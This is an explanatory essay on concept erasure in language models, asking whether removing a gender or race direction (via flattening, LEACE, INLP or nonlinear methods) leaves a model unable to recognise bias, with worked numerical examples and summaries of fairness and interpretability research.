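# Does Erasing a Concept from a Model Destroy Its Capacity to Reason About It?

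## What is the argument that erasing a concept blinds a model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text that people wrote, and they absorb the stereotypes in it. Changing a model to reduce its biased output is called debiasing. Some debiasing methods leave concepts such as gender and race in place and change how the model uses them. Others try to remove the concepts, on the reasoning that a model with no notion of gender can't treat women worse than men. Several researchers have objected that such a model also couldn't recognize when someone else treats women worse than men. Whether they are right depends largely on what it means to remove a concept from a model.

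### Concepts as directions

The idea is easiest to see in word embeddings, which are older and simpler than today's language models. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, which an algorithm calculates from the words that tend to appear around it. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) studied an embedding called GloVe, which has 2.2 million entries of 300 numbers each and was built from a web crawl of about 840 billion words. The numbers place each word at a point in a 300-dimensional space, where words with similar uses lie close together. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "uncle" to "aunt", and as the step between other pairs that differ only in gender. This shared step is a concept direction, meaning a direction along which a concept,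 here gender, varies. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) pioneered the use of this direction to find and remove gender bias.

Words with no gender in their definition also lean male or female. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured how much closer 50 occupation words lie to female words than to male ones, and the result correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in 2015 US labour statistics.

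A language model does something similar but computes new numbers for every sentence, so "nurse" gets different numbers in different contexts. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). To find a gender direction among activations, researchers usually run the model on texts about women and texts about men, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes this as the standard method. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) describes an earlier technique that trains a gender classifier and uses its weights to locate what to remove. Researchers also use probes to test the model after erasure.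 If a new probe can still tell the genders apart, the concept is still there.

Once researchers have found a concept's direction, they can steer the model by pushing its activations along that direction while it runs, or flatten the activations by removing their component along it. If v is an activation and u is the gender direction, scaled to length one, then v·u measures how far v extends along u, and the flattened activation v − (v·u)u has no component along u. Flattening is the simplest form of concept erasure, which means changing activations or weights so that nobody can read the concept from them any more. *LEACE* (2023) gives two uses for erasure. One is fairness, for instance keeping a classifier from using race. The other is research, since removing a concept and watching what changes shows what the model was using it for.

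This literature uses the word "concept" in a minimal sense. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) takes its definition from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, for whom a concept is a convex region of a representation space (a region with no dents or holes). That definition doesn't require a model to understand anything.

Most debiasing methods do not erase a concept. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc, 2022) surveys the main ones, and only some subtract a direction. Another swaps "her" and "him" in the training text, so that nurses and engineers appear with both pronouns. Another adjusts the probabilities of the model's next words without changing what the model knows. This last method is closer to suppression, which stops a model from expressing a concept but leaves its internal representation in place. The argument about blindness applies most directly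 to erasure. How far it applies to suppression is a separate question, and people who make the argument do not always distinguish the two.

### What "removing bias" can remove

Suppose a manager writes, "Let's keep Anna on the client calls, the server work is very technical." A reader who sees a problem here knows that Anna is probably a woman, that women are stereotyped as less technical, and that it is unfair to assign work based on a stereotype. "Removing bias" could mean removing any of these: the attribute (gender), the association (women with a lack of technical skill), or the concept of bias itself.

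Each loss would spoil the judgement about Anna for a different reason. Without the attribute, a model would not identify Anna as a woman, only as an employee in a sentence about two kinds of work. Without the association, it could identify her as a woman but not link that to anything that matters for the judgement. Without the concept of bias, it might register both facts and still judge the manager to be sensible.

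The distinction between attribute and association dates from the start of the field. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* separates words that have a gender by definition, such as "sister", from words that ought to be neutral, such as "receptionist", which makes it possible to remove gender from the neutral words and keep it in the others. This approach mostly targets the association between gender and the neutral words. The paper contrasts it with an independent proposal by a researcher named Schmidt, who aimed to remove the attribute itself by taking gender out of the embedding entirely.

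Trying to erase a concept may fail to remove it completely, or may remove other things too. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) reports that words with a stereotyped gender, such as "hairdresser" and "captain", still cluster with others of the same stereotyped gender after the gender direction is removed. The direction measures the association but isn't its source, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a model fair through erasure. According to the blindness argument, this is probably the worst outcome, because the model keeps the stereotyped associations but loses the label it would need to detect them.

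A developer could delete the concept of bias by accident, though hardly anyone sets out to do so. For example, a crude filter meant to remove racist text from the training data might also discard essays about racism.

### Four capacities

"Blind" could mean that a model lacks any of at least four abilities. A model encodes a concept when a probe can read the concept from its activations, and expresses the concept when it shows in the model's output. A model recognizes the concept when it can identify it in a text or a decision, and reasons about the concept when it can work out what follows in a case unlike the ones in the training data.

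GloVe encodes the gender make-up of 50 occupations with some precision, but it recognises nothing, because it is a lookup table. So encoding a concept is not enough to recognise it. The blindness argument depends on a different claim, that a model can't recognise a concept without encoding it, and GloVe is not evidence for or against that.

Tests of recognition and reasoning look quite different from a probe. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, adapted one item from an existing bias benchmark. Two people enter a lawyer's office, one carrying a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair, and someone asks which of them failed to follow the discussion. The model has to recognize a stereotype by picking the answer that would be the more harmful assumption. Another item comes closer to reasoning. A clothing shop bans headwear for staff, and the model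 must work out whether the shop could refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap or a hijab. To answer correctly, the model has to combine a rule of US employment law about religious practice with the knowledge of what a hijab is.

A model could do well on the wheelchair item because its training data included many like it, and still fail on the hijab one. It could also encode religion well but decline to discuss it. So without further evidence, we can infer little about one capacity from a result about another.

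### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To recognise bias against a group in a text or a decision, a model must represent that group.
2. Erasing the concept removes the model's representation of the group.
3. So the erased model cannot recognise bias against the group.
4. To reason about bias in a new case, a model must first recognise what in the case bears on the group. So the erased model cannot generalise about such bias either.

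The opening premise is hard to deny for a case like Anna's, where her name is the only sign of the problem. Wang and colleagues make a closely related point about the association between women and shopping, which may look harmful but which a model needs to represent in order to recognise the stereotype. The premise concerns the attribute rather than the association, though Anna's case seems to need both. The premise is weaker where the bias is visible in the wording. A model could learn to flag a slur as abusive the way a spam filter flags a phrase, without representing whom the slur insults.

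The argument uses "represent" in two senses. In the opening premise, a representation is any information about the group, in any form, that the model can use. In the step about erasure, it is only the information that erasure methods are designed to remove. *LEACE* and *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* both block linear predictors, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* also tried to remove gender from curved patterns, but found that no single family of such patterns held all of it, and it calls non-linear erasure an open problem. If a model can use information that a linear probe cannot read, it may pass every test of erasure and still recognise sexism. The conclusion follows only if erasure removes all the information about the group that the model could use.

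### Who has made the argument, and who wants the opposite

The argument dates back to at least 2016. Under the heading "Awareness is better than blindness", Caliskan-Islam and colleagues described an AI system as perception followed by action. Debiasing an embedding changes the perception, they wrote, and leaves the system with "an incomplete understanding of the world". They called this "fairness through blindness", adapting a phrase from a 2012 paper by Dwork and others, but noted that their own argument was different. For example, gender stereotypes about occupations are bad information for a program that judges job applicants, but the right information for one that reads historical job advertisements to infer whether men or women did the work. They preferred to correct the action, much as people can hold implicit biases and still follow an explicit rule against acting on them. They were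 worried about lost meaning and accuracy in general, and did not quite make the narrower, later claim that the debiased system would fail to recognise prejudice.

Yifei and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own method, which shrinks bias directions. They warned that removing the signal for gender or race could severely hamper a model's use in gender studies or critical race theory, where researchers sometimes want to see the bias in a body of text.

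Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) make the argument most directly in *Aligned but Blind*, which compares language models before and after alignment training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. They suggest that debiasing strategies which suppress sensitive concepts can "unintentionally reduce a model's ability to detect bias". They claim only that this can happen, and offer it as a generalisation for future work to test. They compare this to people avoiding mention of race so as not to seem prejudiced, but caution against taking the comparison too far, because people's reasons for not seeing race may be strategic in ways a model's are not.

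Karvonen and Marks set out to do what proponents of this argument warn against. In hiring, they found that prompts telling a model to ignore race and gender were unreliable, and they were drawn instead to removing its "ability to represent or process demographic attributes altogether". They argue that real hiring prompts vary too much for any instruction to cover them all, whereas a direction inside the model tends to stay the same from one prompt to the next. Later in the paper they narrow the aim to neutralising the influence of race and gender on decisions such as whom to interview, without necessarily erasing every representation of either. They allow that the edited model might still know the stereotype about nurses.

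So the two camps disagree less than their phrasing suggests. A program that screens CVs doesn't need to recognise sexism as long as its decisions aren't sexist, but a program that audits someone else's screening does. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had already said that remedies should fit the application. The two camps strongly disagree only when one model, with one permanent edit, has to do both jobs.

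### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the argument holds that erasing a concept destroys the model's capacity to reason about it. It predicts that a model without the concept of gender will do no better than chance at recognising sexism, however it is prompted, even when the text states that the employee is a woman. In principle, one model that has lost the concept and still recognises sexism would refute this, but in practice the refutation depends on verifying that the concept is gone. Karvonen and Marks edit activations while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged, so switching the edit off restores the original model. For edits of this kind, the strong version can only be a claim about the model with the edit in place.

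In the weak version of the argument, erasing a concept makes recognition worse in some contexts. The drop should be largest where a reader has to infer the group from a name, or from a word like "black" that could also be a colour, and small or absent where the group is obvious. This is the version that Sun and colleagues' wording supports.

Wang and colleagues added four different debiasing instructions to the prompts of three large models and measured how often the models picked the right group on questions where groups really do differ. The score fell in nearly every instance, though questions about asylum claims were an exception. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was once it was told to be fair. Instructions pushing the other way raised the score but also led the models to report differences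 where there were none. The drop in scores is consistent with the argument that erasing a concept blinds a model, but it doesn't test that argument directly, because an instruction leaves the weights unchanged and the knowledge is presumably still there. The experiment shows that pressure to be unbiased can change what a model says about groups, but not whether the model stopped recognising the difference or only stopped reporting it.

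Almost any drop in a score will seem to confirm the weak version, unlike the strong one, so a fair test needs a comparison. If erasing gender blinds a model to sexism, its recognition of sexism should fall by more than its recognition of, say, religious prejudice. If both fall by about the same amount, the edit has probably damaged the model as a whole.

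## What does removing a direction take out of a model, and what does it leave?

The blindness argument assumes that erasing a concept removes a model's representation of the group. Flattening, the simplest edit, removes an activation's component along the concept direction. It replaces the activation v with v − (v·u)u, where u is a unit vector in that direction. If the concept is gender and u points along the first coordinate, (3, 5, 2) becomes (0, 5, 2). Every activation now has the same first coordinate, so no method can recover gender from that coordinate. The other coordinates don't change, so any information they hold about gender remains.

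### Why one direction is rarely enough

Suppose that one coordinate tracks pronouns and another tracks first names, more noisily. A classifier trained to distinguish texts about women from texts about men will rely mostly on the pronoun coordinate. Removing the component of the activations along that classifier's weight vector eliminates most of the pronoun signal but leaves much of the name signal, so a second classifier can still tell the genders apart.

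Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, deals with this by repeating the removal. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the part of the activations that lies along its weights, then repeats both steps on what is left. A classifier's nullspace is the set of directions that don't affect its score, so projecting onto it removes everything that classifier used. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes the concept's influence as fading gradually over the rounds.

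*LEACE* reports a test of erasing part of speech from BERT, an older language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of those dimensions, but a classifier could still predict a word's part of speech better than by always guessing the most common class. The paper's own method removed 17 dimensions. INLP also damages useful information unrelated to the concept, so much that a model edited this way at several layers produces gibberish.

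### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repetition with a single calculation. It rests on a theorem about linear guardedness. Activations linearly guard a concept when no linear predictor of it does better than a constant guess under any convex loss. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, as is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, but a count of mistakes is not.

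The theorem in *LEACE* is that activations linearly guard a concept if and only if every group has the same average activation.

The proof first takes the case where the group averages are equal. For any linear predictor, replacing each person's activation with their group's average can't increase the loss, because the loss is convex. The predictor then gives everyone the same answer, so no linear predictor beats the best constant guess. If the averages differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant guess lowers the cross-entropy loss, so a linear predictor beats the constant.

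With two groups, removing the direction of the difference between their averages once is enough. INLP takes more steps because it removes the direction of a classifier's weights, which favour the most reliable coordinates and so rarely point the same way as that difference.

Many edits make the averages equal, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. For two groups its formula reduces to

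r(x) = x − s(x)δ, where s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Here x is an activation, μ is the average activation over everyone, and δ is the difference between the two group averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies and which numbers vary together. The score s(x) estimates how far x leans towards one group, giving more weight to the reliable numbers, and the edit subtracts s(x) times δ from x. LEACE disturbs the activations less than simple flattening because it measures the lean along one direction and subtracts along another, while simple flattening uses the same direction for both.

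### What equal averages leave behind

If half of group A's activations are −1 and half are +1, while all of group B's are 0, both groups average 0, so by the theorem no linear predictor beats a constant. Suppose the groups are the same size, with A labeled 1 and B labeled 0. A linear predictor b + wx, where x is the activation, then has an average squared error of (1 − b)²/2 + b²/2 + w²/2, which is smallest when b = 1/2 and w = 0. A linear probe trained on these data will therefore learn to ignore x, and the researcher will conclude that the concept is gone.

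Yet the rule "guess A whenever x is above 0.5" is right 75% of the time, since it catches half of group A and makes no mistakes on group B. The rule uses a linear score, but the theorem doesn't exclude it, because the theorem covers only convex losses and the error rate isn't one. A classifier that uses x² can separate the two groups perfectly.

Language models can use nonlinear patterns, because each layer applies a nonlinear function as well as adding up its inputs. These patterns can remain after linear erasure. *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) applied LEACE to the final activations of four language models that had read short biographies. A linear classifier could no longer find the person's gender in the edited activations, but a two-layer neural network could.

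Even a linear classifier can pick up some of what remains, if its task is something other than predicting gender. *LEACE* used the same kind of data, about 400,000 biographies from Bias in Bios, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. It measured bias as the gap between how often a classifier correctly identifies women's professions and men's. With gender erased from BERT's activations, an existing profession classifier's gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the classifier on the erased activations brought the gap back up to 0.158. This is probably because LEACE equalises the average activations for women and men overall, but not within a single profession such as surgery.

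### A midpoint instead of zero

Flattening has a practical problem too. Suppose that texts about women average 40 along the gender direction and texts about men average 44. Flattening sends them all to 0, a value that the later layers may never have met in training. Affine concept editing sends them to 42 instead. If m₁ and m₂ are the two group averages, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where b = (m₁·u + m₂·u)/2

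Karvonen and Marks apply it to race and gender together, at every layer and every token. They first tried zeroing, after which two of their models still gave valid answers but Google's Gemma-3 models no longer could.

For a single direction u, zeroing and affine editing remove the same information, because each sets every activation's component along u to a constant. They differ only in the value of that constant. So when a model breaks after zeroing but works after affine editing, as Gemma-3 did, the breakage is not evidence that the model needed the concept.

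Karvonen and Marks also adjust the direction they remove. They divide each number in the difference between the group averages by that number's standard deviation across activations, which did less harm to Gemma-3's general performance. The adjusted direction usually no longer matches the difference between the averages, so removing it leaves some of that difference in place. By LEACE's theorem, a linear probe should then still beat a constant guess. This may not matter for their goal of changing hiring decisions, but anyone who cites their edited models as cases of erasure should run the probe first.

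### A hundred applicants

The argument about blindness works when the information is actually gone. Suppose a company accepts 40 of 50 applicants from group A and 20 of 50 from group B. The acceptance rates are 80% and 40%, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the company then deletes the column that gives each applicant's group, an auditor can compute only that it accepted 60 of 100 applicants. The total would be the same if the company had accepted 60% of each group, or everyone from A and 20% of B, or the reverse. No auditor could tell these cases apart, because the remaining records would be identical.

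Deleting the column doesn't fully erase the group. Two thirds of the accepted applicants come from A and three quarters of the rejected ones come from B, so someone who guesses the group from the decision alone will be right for 70 of the 100 applicants. To prevent this, an edit would also have to obscure who was accepted. Jourdan and colleagues allow for the same problem in the biographies. They work out how accurately one could guess a person's gender from occupation alone, and treat that accuracy as the lowest worth aiming for. Complete erasure would therefore deprive an auditor of some of the evidence about the decisions as well as the group labels.

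Linear erasure does far less. Store each applicant as two numbers, one for the decision (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected) and one for the group (1 for A, 0 for B), and apply the LEACE formula. The group number becomes 0.5 for everyone. The decision number falls by 0.2 for group A and rises by 0.2 for group B, which brings both averages to 0.6:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
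| Group A | 0.8 (40 people) | −0.2 (10 people) | 0.6 |
| Group B | 1.2 (20 people) | 0.2 (30 people) | 0.6 |

The averages match, so no linear predictor of the group beats a constant, as LEACE guarantees. But the four kinds of applicant still have four different numbers. A flexible enough predictor that learned which number goes with which kind could recover every applicant's group and decision, and therefore the 40-point gap.

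Losing the group labels of these applicants is also different from losing the idea of groups. An auditor without the column still knows what an acceptance gap is and could calculate one from the next company's records. Something similar is probably true of a model. Making texts about women look like texts about men doesn't make a discussion of sex discrimination look like one about an unrelated topic such as gardening, and the method isn't designed to do that. If the edit stays on while the model reads a new table, the model may have trouble telling which row is "men" and which is "women", but it could still detect that one row contains 80% and the other 40%.

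### What an edit at one layer doesn't reach

Erasing a concept from one activation can leave copies of the same information elsewhere in a language model. Each layer computes a new activation for a token from the previous layer's activations for that token and the ones before it. Suppose a researcher erases gender at layer 10, and only for the token "Anna". The name is still in the prompt, and the earlier layers have already processed it. Other tokens, perhaps a "she" in the next sentence, still have their own activations, and the weights that connect names with genders haven't changed. A later layer could take gender from one of the unedited tokens and put it back.

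It is hard to say how often a model rebuilds a concept after it has been erased at one layer. The nearest evidence comes from concept scrubbing, the procedure *LEACE* uses to erase a concept from a whole model. It edits the layers in order, calculating each layer's edit from the activations produced by the earlier edits. *LEACE* warns that calculating every edit from the original model and applying them all at once may fail to erase the concept fully, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at every later one. This is a reason to doubt that erasing a concept at one layer keeps it out of the next, though it isn't a measurement of a model rebuilding a concept.

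The text itself also contains many clues that a model can use to rebuild a concept. Jourdan and colleagues removed explicit signs of gender, such as "he" and "her", from the biographies and trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict gender from the rest. It was right 90% of the time, compared with 99% on the full text. So a model can still infer gender quite well without the obvious markers if it can learn to use the remaining clues.

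### Erasing what linear probes miss

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* left non-linear erasure as an open problem in 2022. A year later, *LEACE* conjectured that nobody could prevent every non-linear method from recovering a concept without damaging the rest of the activation, unless they knew in detail how the data were generated. Researchers have made considerable progress since then, but they still have no general guarantee.

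According to *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026), complete erasure requires zero mutual information between the edited activations and the concept, which means that knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. The activations must therefore have the same distribution for every value of the concept, not just the same average. Setting every activation to the same value would meet this requirement, so a useful method must also preserve as much other information as possible.

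One could start by matching the groups' spreads as well as their averages, which would rule out the example with −1 and +1. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) derived an edit, QLEACE, that gives every group the same averages and covariances. They used it to remove information about what each picture showed, then trained image classifiers on the edited pictures. Simple networks learned more slowly, as expected. Two newer designs also learned slowly for about 16 passes through the data, but then their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than when the same designs were trained on unedited pictures.

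Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. QLEACE applies a different transformation to each class, which adds a pattern to the pictures that depends on the class, and a capable network can learn that pattern. A variant that treats every picture alike avoids this but leaves some of the information in place. They conclude that the known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable. Their networks learned from the edited data. A frozen language model wouldn't, but a new probe would, and so would a model trained further with the edit in place.

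*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) returns to flattening, but across many dimensions at once. The method searches for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions as similar as possible. Since the same projection applies to every example, it can't add information about the group. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer erases the concept more thoroughly but also loses more of the other information, and no number suits every purpose.

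Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of small networks that gradually reduce any statistical dependence, linear or non-linear, between the activations and the concept. They tested it on Bias in Bios and on two sets of tweets in which dialect stood in for the writer's race. After the best of the earlier methods, non-linear probes could still predict the concept 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance. Obliviator brought them close to chance in all of these tests. When it could use labels for the task that the activations were meant to serve, it often preserved performance on that task well. Performance fell more without those labels, and also when the researchers skewed the data so that happy tweets were mostly in one dialect and sad ones in the other, which is the situation in which people usually want to remove a bias.

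*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives the most explicit guarantee. Its method trains two networks together. An encoder turns an activation into an erased version, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original from the erased version and the group label. If the reconstruction is perfect and the erased version is statistically independent of the label, the erased version holds no information about the group and all the information about everything else. The proof assumes that "everything else" is itself independent of the group. That assumption fails for the hundred applicants, because the decisions depend on the group, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible in such cases. The proof also doesn't show that training will meet both conditions.

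In their own comparison on Bias in Bios, their method kept more information about professions than Obliviator did at about the same level of gender leakage. All the figures are approximate, and guessing at random gets a person's gender right about 56% of the time on BERT's activations:

| Model that produced the activations | Accuracy at predicting gender after erasure | Accuracy at predicting profession, Simai and colleagues | Accuracy at predicting profession, Obliviator |
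|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

So erasure can bring a non-linear probe close to chance and still leave a lot of useful information. Akbari and colleagues had already seen a mild loss on DeepSeek when their method could use the profession labels. They suggest that the size of the loss reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. That seems right about the differences between models, but it must have a limit, because as long as some professions employ mostly women, activations that reveal a person's profession exactly will also reveal something about their gender.

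Another obstacle, according to Saillenfest, is that an ideal eraser would have to know which group each activation belongs to, so that it could move each group separately onto a shared distribution. In real data the groups overlap, so the eraser will sometimes guess wrong, and each wrong guess leaves the match imperfect. He still calls general non-linear erasure an open challenge. Simai and colleagues say that their method is "not a fairness guarantee", and that too little erasure can give people a false sense of protection.

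Where the erasure happens also matters for the argument about blindness. In their tests, Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues both take one list of numbers per text from a language model, erase the concept from that list, and give the result to a separate classifier. This leaves the classifier with almost no access to gender, but the language model loses nothing because it has already processed the text.

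## What does it mean for concepts to be entangled, and how is it measured?

Erasing gender from biographies usually made a classifier less accurate about professions. Concepts like these are entangled, meaning that their representations overlap, so editing one changes the other. The overlap can arise for three different reasons.

Two concepts may be entangled because a model stores them along similar directions, even though they are unrelated. They may also occur together in the data, as "nurse" and "woman" do, so that a method for finding one partly finds the other. Or one concept may depend on the other for its meaning. For example, the stereotype that women are less technical is a belief about women, so a model can't represent it without representing women in some form.

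Better data, or a better choice of which direction to remove, can in principle reduce the effects of correlation and the overlap between directions, but neither can remove a dependence in meaning. The blindness argument relies mainly on this dependence, while most measurements of entanglement are about directions and correlations.

### Overlapping directions

Suppose gender varies along a unit vector a and technical skill along a unit vector b, and let c = a·b be the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and a cosine of 1 means they are the same. Removing the activations' component along a turns b into b − ca, which has length √(1 − c²).

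How much the model loses depends on how its later layers read technical skill. A readout is the set of weights that turns an activation into a score for one concept. The simplest readout for technical skill takes the dot product of the activation with b. One unit of technical skill adds b·b = 1 to the score before the edit and b·(b − ca) = 1 − c² after it.

| Cosine between the directions | Length left after the edit | Signal that reaches an unchanged readout |
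|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

A readout retrained after the edit can recover more than the unchanged one. Let a be (1, 0) and b be (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. An activation with g units of gender and t units of technical skill is then (g + 0.6t, 0.8t). Flattening sets the first number to zero and leaves the second. The unchanged readout multiplies 0.8t by 0.8 and gets 0.64t, but a retrained probe would learn to divide by 0.8 and recover t exactly. This also amplifies any noise in what is left, by a factor of 3.2 when the cosine is 0.95. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove a matching limit for edits: a linear edit that deletes one direction and keeps the other intact must stretch some activations by at least 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine. If the two directions lie on the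 same line, no linear edit can delete one and keep the other.

A new probe may find information about technical skill in the edited model's activations that the model can no longer fully use, because nobody has retrained its later layers. The probe can therefore overstate what the model can still do. Judging the model only by its behaviour can make the loss of information look larger than it is.

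The figure of 1 − c² also applies only to a readout that points along b. A readout with the weights (0, 1.25) gives exactly t both before and after the edit, because it gives gender no weight. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap although a suitable probe reads each one perfectly. The cosine alone therefore doesn't predict the damage, because flattening gender does no harm if the model's own layers read technical skill this way.

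Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case of entanglement, in which two features, A and B, point in opposite directions. They used 30 small networks that compress 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstruct them. Removing B's direction reduced detection of B to chance but also raised the average error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE had about the same effect. Suppressing B by training only the output layer to stop reconstructing it left the error on A at 0.020. But B was still in the network, and restoring a single number in the output layer raised detection of B from 0.50 to 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

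### Superposition

A space with M dimensions has room for only M perpendicular directions. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. This can work because most features are absent from any given text, so two that share a direction rarely interfere with each other. In a separate set of runs, Samanta and colleagues let the network choose its own directions. The directions for A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs when the features occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when the researchers did most to keep them from occurring together. That setting also changed how often each feature occurred, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of co-occurrence.

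Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the unit direction of feature i. The measure takes the absolute value because flattening a direction also removes the opposite direction. It depends only on each feature's closest neighbour.

The Welch bound gives a limit on how well a model can spread its features out. However it arranges N directions in M dimensions, with N greater than M, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of at least

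√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For three directions in a plane, the bound is √(1/4) = 0.5, and directions spaced 120 degrees apart reach it.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source had four distinct sequences, giving 12 features in activations with only 4 dimensions. The bound for this setup is 0.43, but the average entanglement was around 0.8. They then made one source rarer than the others and trained ten models at each level of rarity. Features from the rare source were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' level as the source supplied more data.

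Crowding doesn't fully explain that 0.8. Four dimensions can hold 12 directions with no two having an absolute cosine above 0.5, for instance if each direction has exactly two nonzero coordinates, equal in size. Training evidently didn't produce such an arrangement. Crowding matters even less in a larger space, since the bound never exceeds 1/√M. For BERT's 768 dimensions that is 0.036, and an overlap of 0.036 would reduce an unchanged readout's signal by about 0.1%. The bound is only a minimum, and a real model may have much larger overlaps. But if gender and some unrelated concept overlap heavily in a model of that size, a shortage of dimensions is probably not the main reason.

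The toy result is more useful as evidence about rare concepts. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity along directions it also uses for more common concepts, so steering against toxicity would damage those concepts too. They then tested this in language models trained on toxic text.

### Which cosine?

A cosine also depends on the coordinates the model uses. To score possible next words, a language model takes the dot product of its final activation with a vector for each word. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one can transform both the activations and the word vectors without changing the model's output. For example, two concepts might correspond to the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) among the word vectors. If we multiply the first coordinate of every word vector by 3 and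 divide the first coordinate of every activation by 3, every dot product stays the same, but the two directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Someone comparing cosines would find no entanglement in the first version of the model and a lot in the second, although both behave identically.

Park and co-authors proposed the causal inner product to deal with this. It makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates the definition. Gender and language are separable, for instance, since "king" and "queen" have the French counterparts "roi" and "reine". *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) estimates the causal inner product by adjusting for covariance. It replaces p·q,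 the ordinary product of two directions, with pᵀΣ⁻¹q, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This cancels the stretching by 3 in the example. Values near zero then suggest that two concepts are separable, and larger ones suggest a remaining association.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first seemed. Park and co-authors reported that separable concepts were close to perpendicular under their inner product. But according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Golechha and Nandi showed in 2024 that random concepts can be nearly perpendicular too, because the space has so many dimensions. We should therefore expect a cosine near zero between gender and another concept by default, and a large cosine is more informative.

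### Correlation in the data

Two directions can also be similar because the researcher estimated them from data in which the concepts often occur together. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, high cheekbones, smiles and slightly open mouths often appear in the same picture, and *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) finds that their estimated directions are very similar. It proposes penalizing overlap when estimating the directions, which does not change the model.

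A probe trained to detect one concept may also use features correlated with it, even when it doesn't need them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assumed conditions that favour the probe. The model is frozen, one part of the activation holds the concept and is enough alone to predict it perfectly, and another part holds the features for some main task. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples. They also assumed that the task features happen to predict the concept among the examples nearest the boundary of an ideal probe. Under these assumptions, the probe always gives some weight to the task features, because tilting the boundary towards them moves the nearest examples further away.

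An example with four kinds of people is enough to show the effect. Each person has two numbers, one for profession (positive for nurses, negative for engineers) and one for gender (positive for women, negative for men).

| Person | Profession and gender before | After one round of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female engineer | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
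| Male engineer | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

A probe that uses only the gender number classifies everyone correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights the two numbers equally does too, but with a margin of 1.41, so training favours it. Removing its direction makes female nurses and male engineers identical, which destroys the information about their professions. It also fails to erase gender, since female engineers and male nurses are still easy to tell apart. A second round removes the only remaining direction, and everyone becomes (0, 0).

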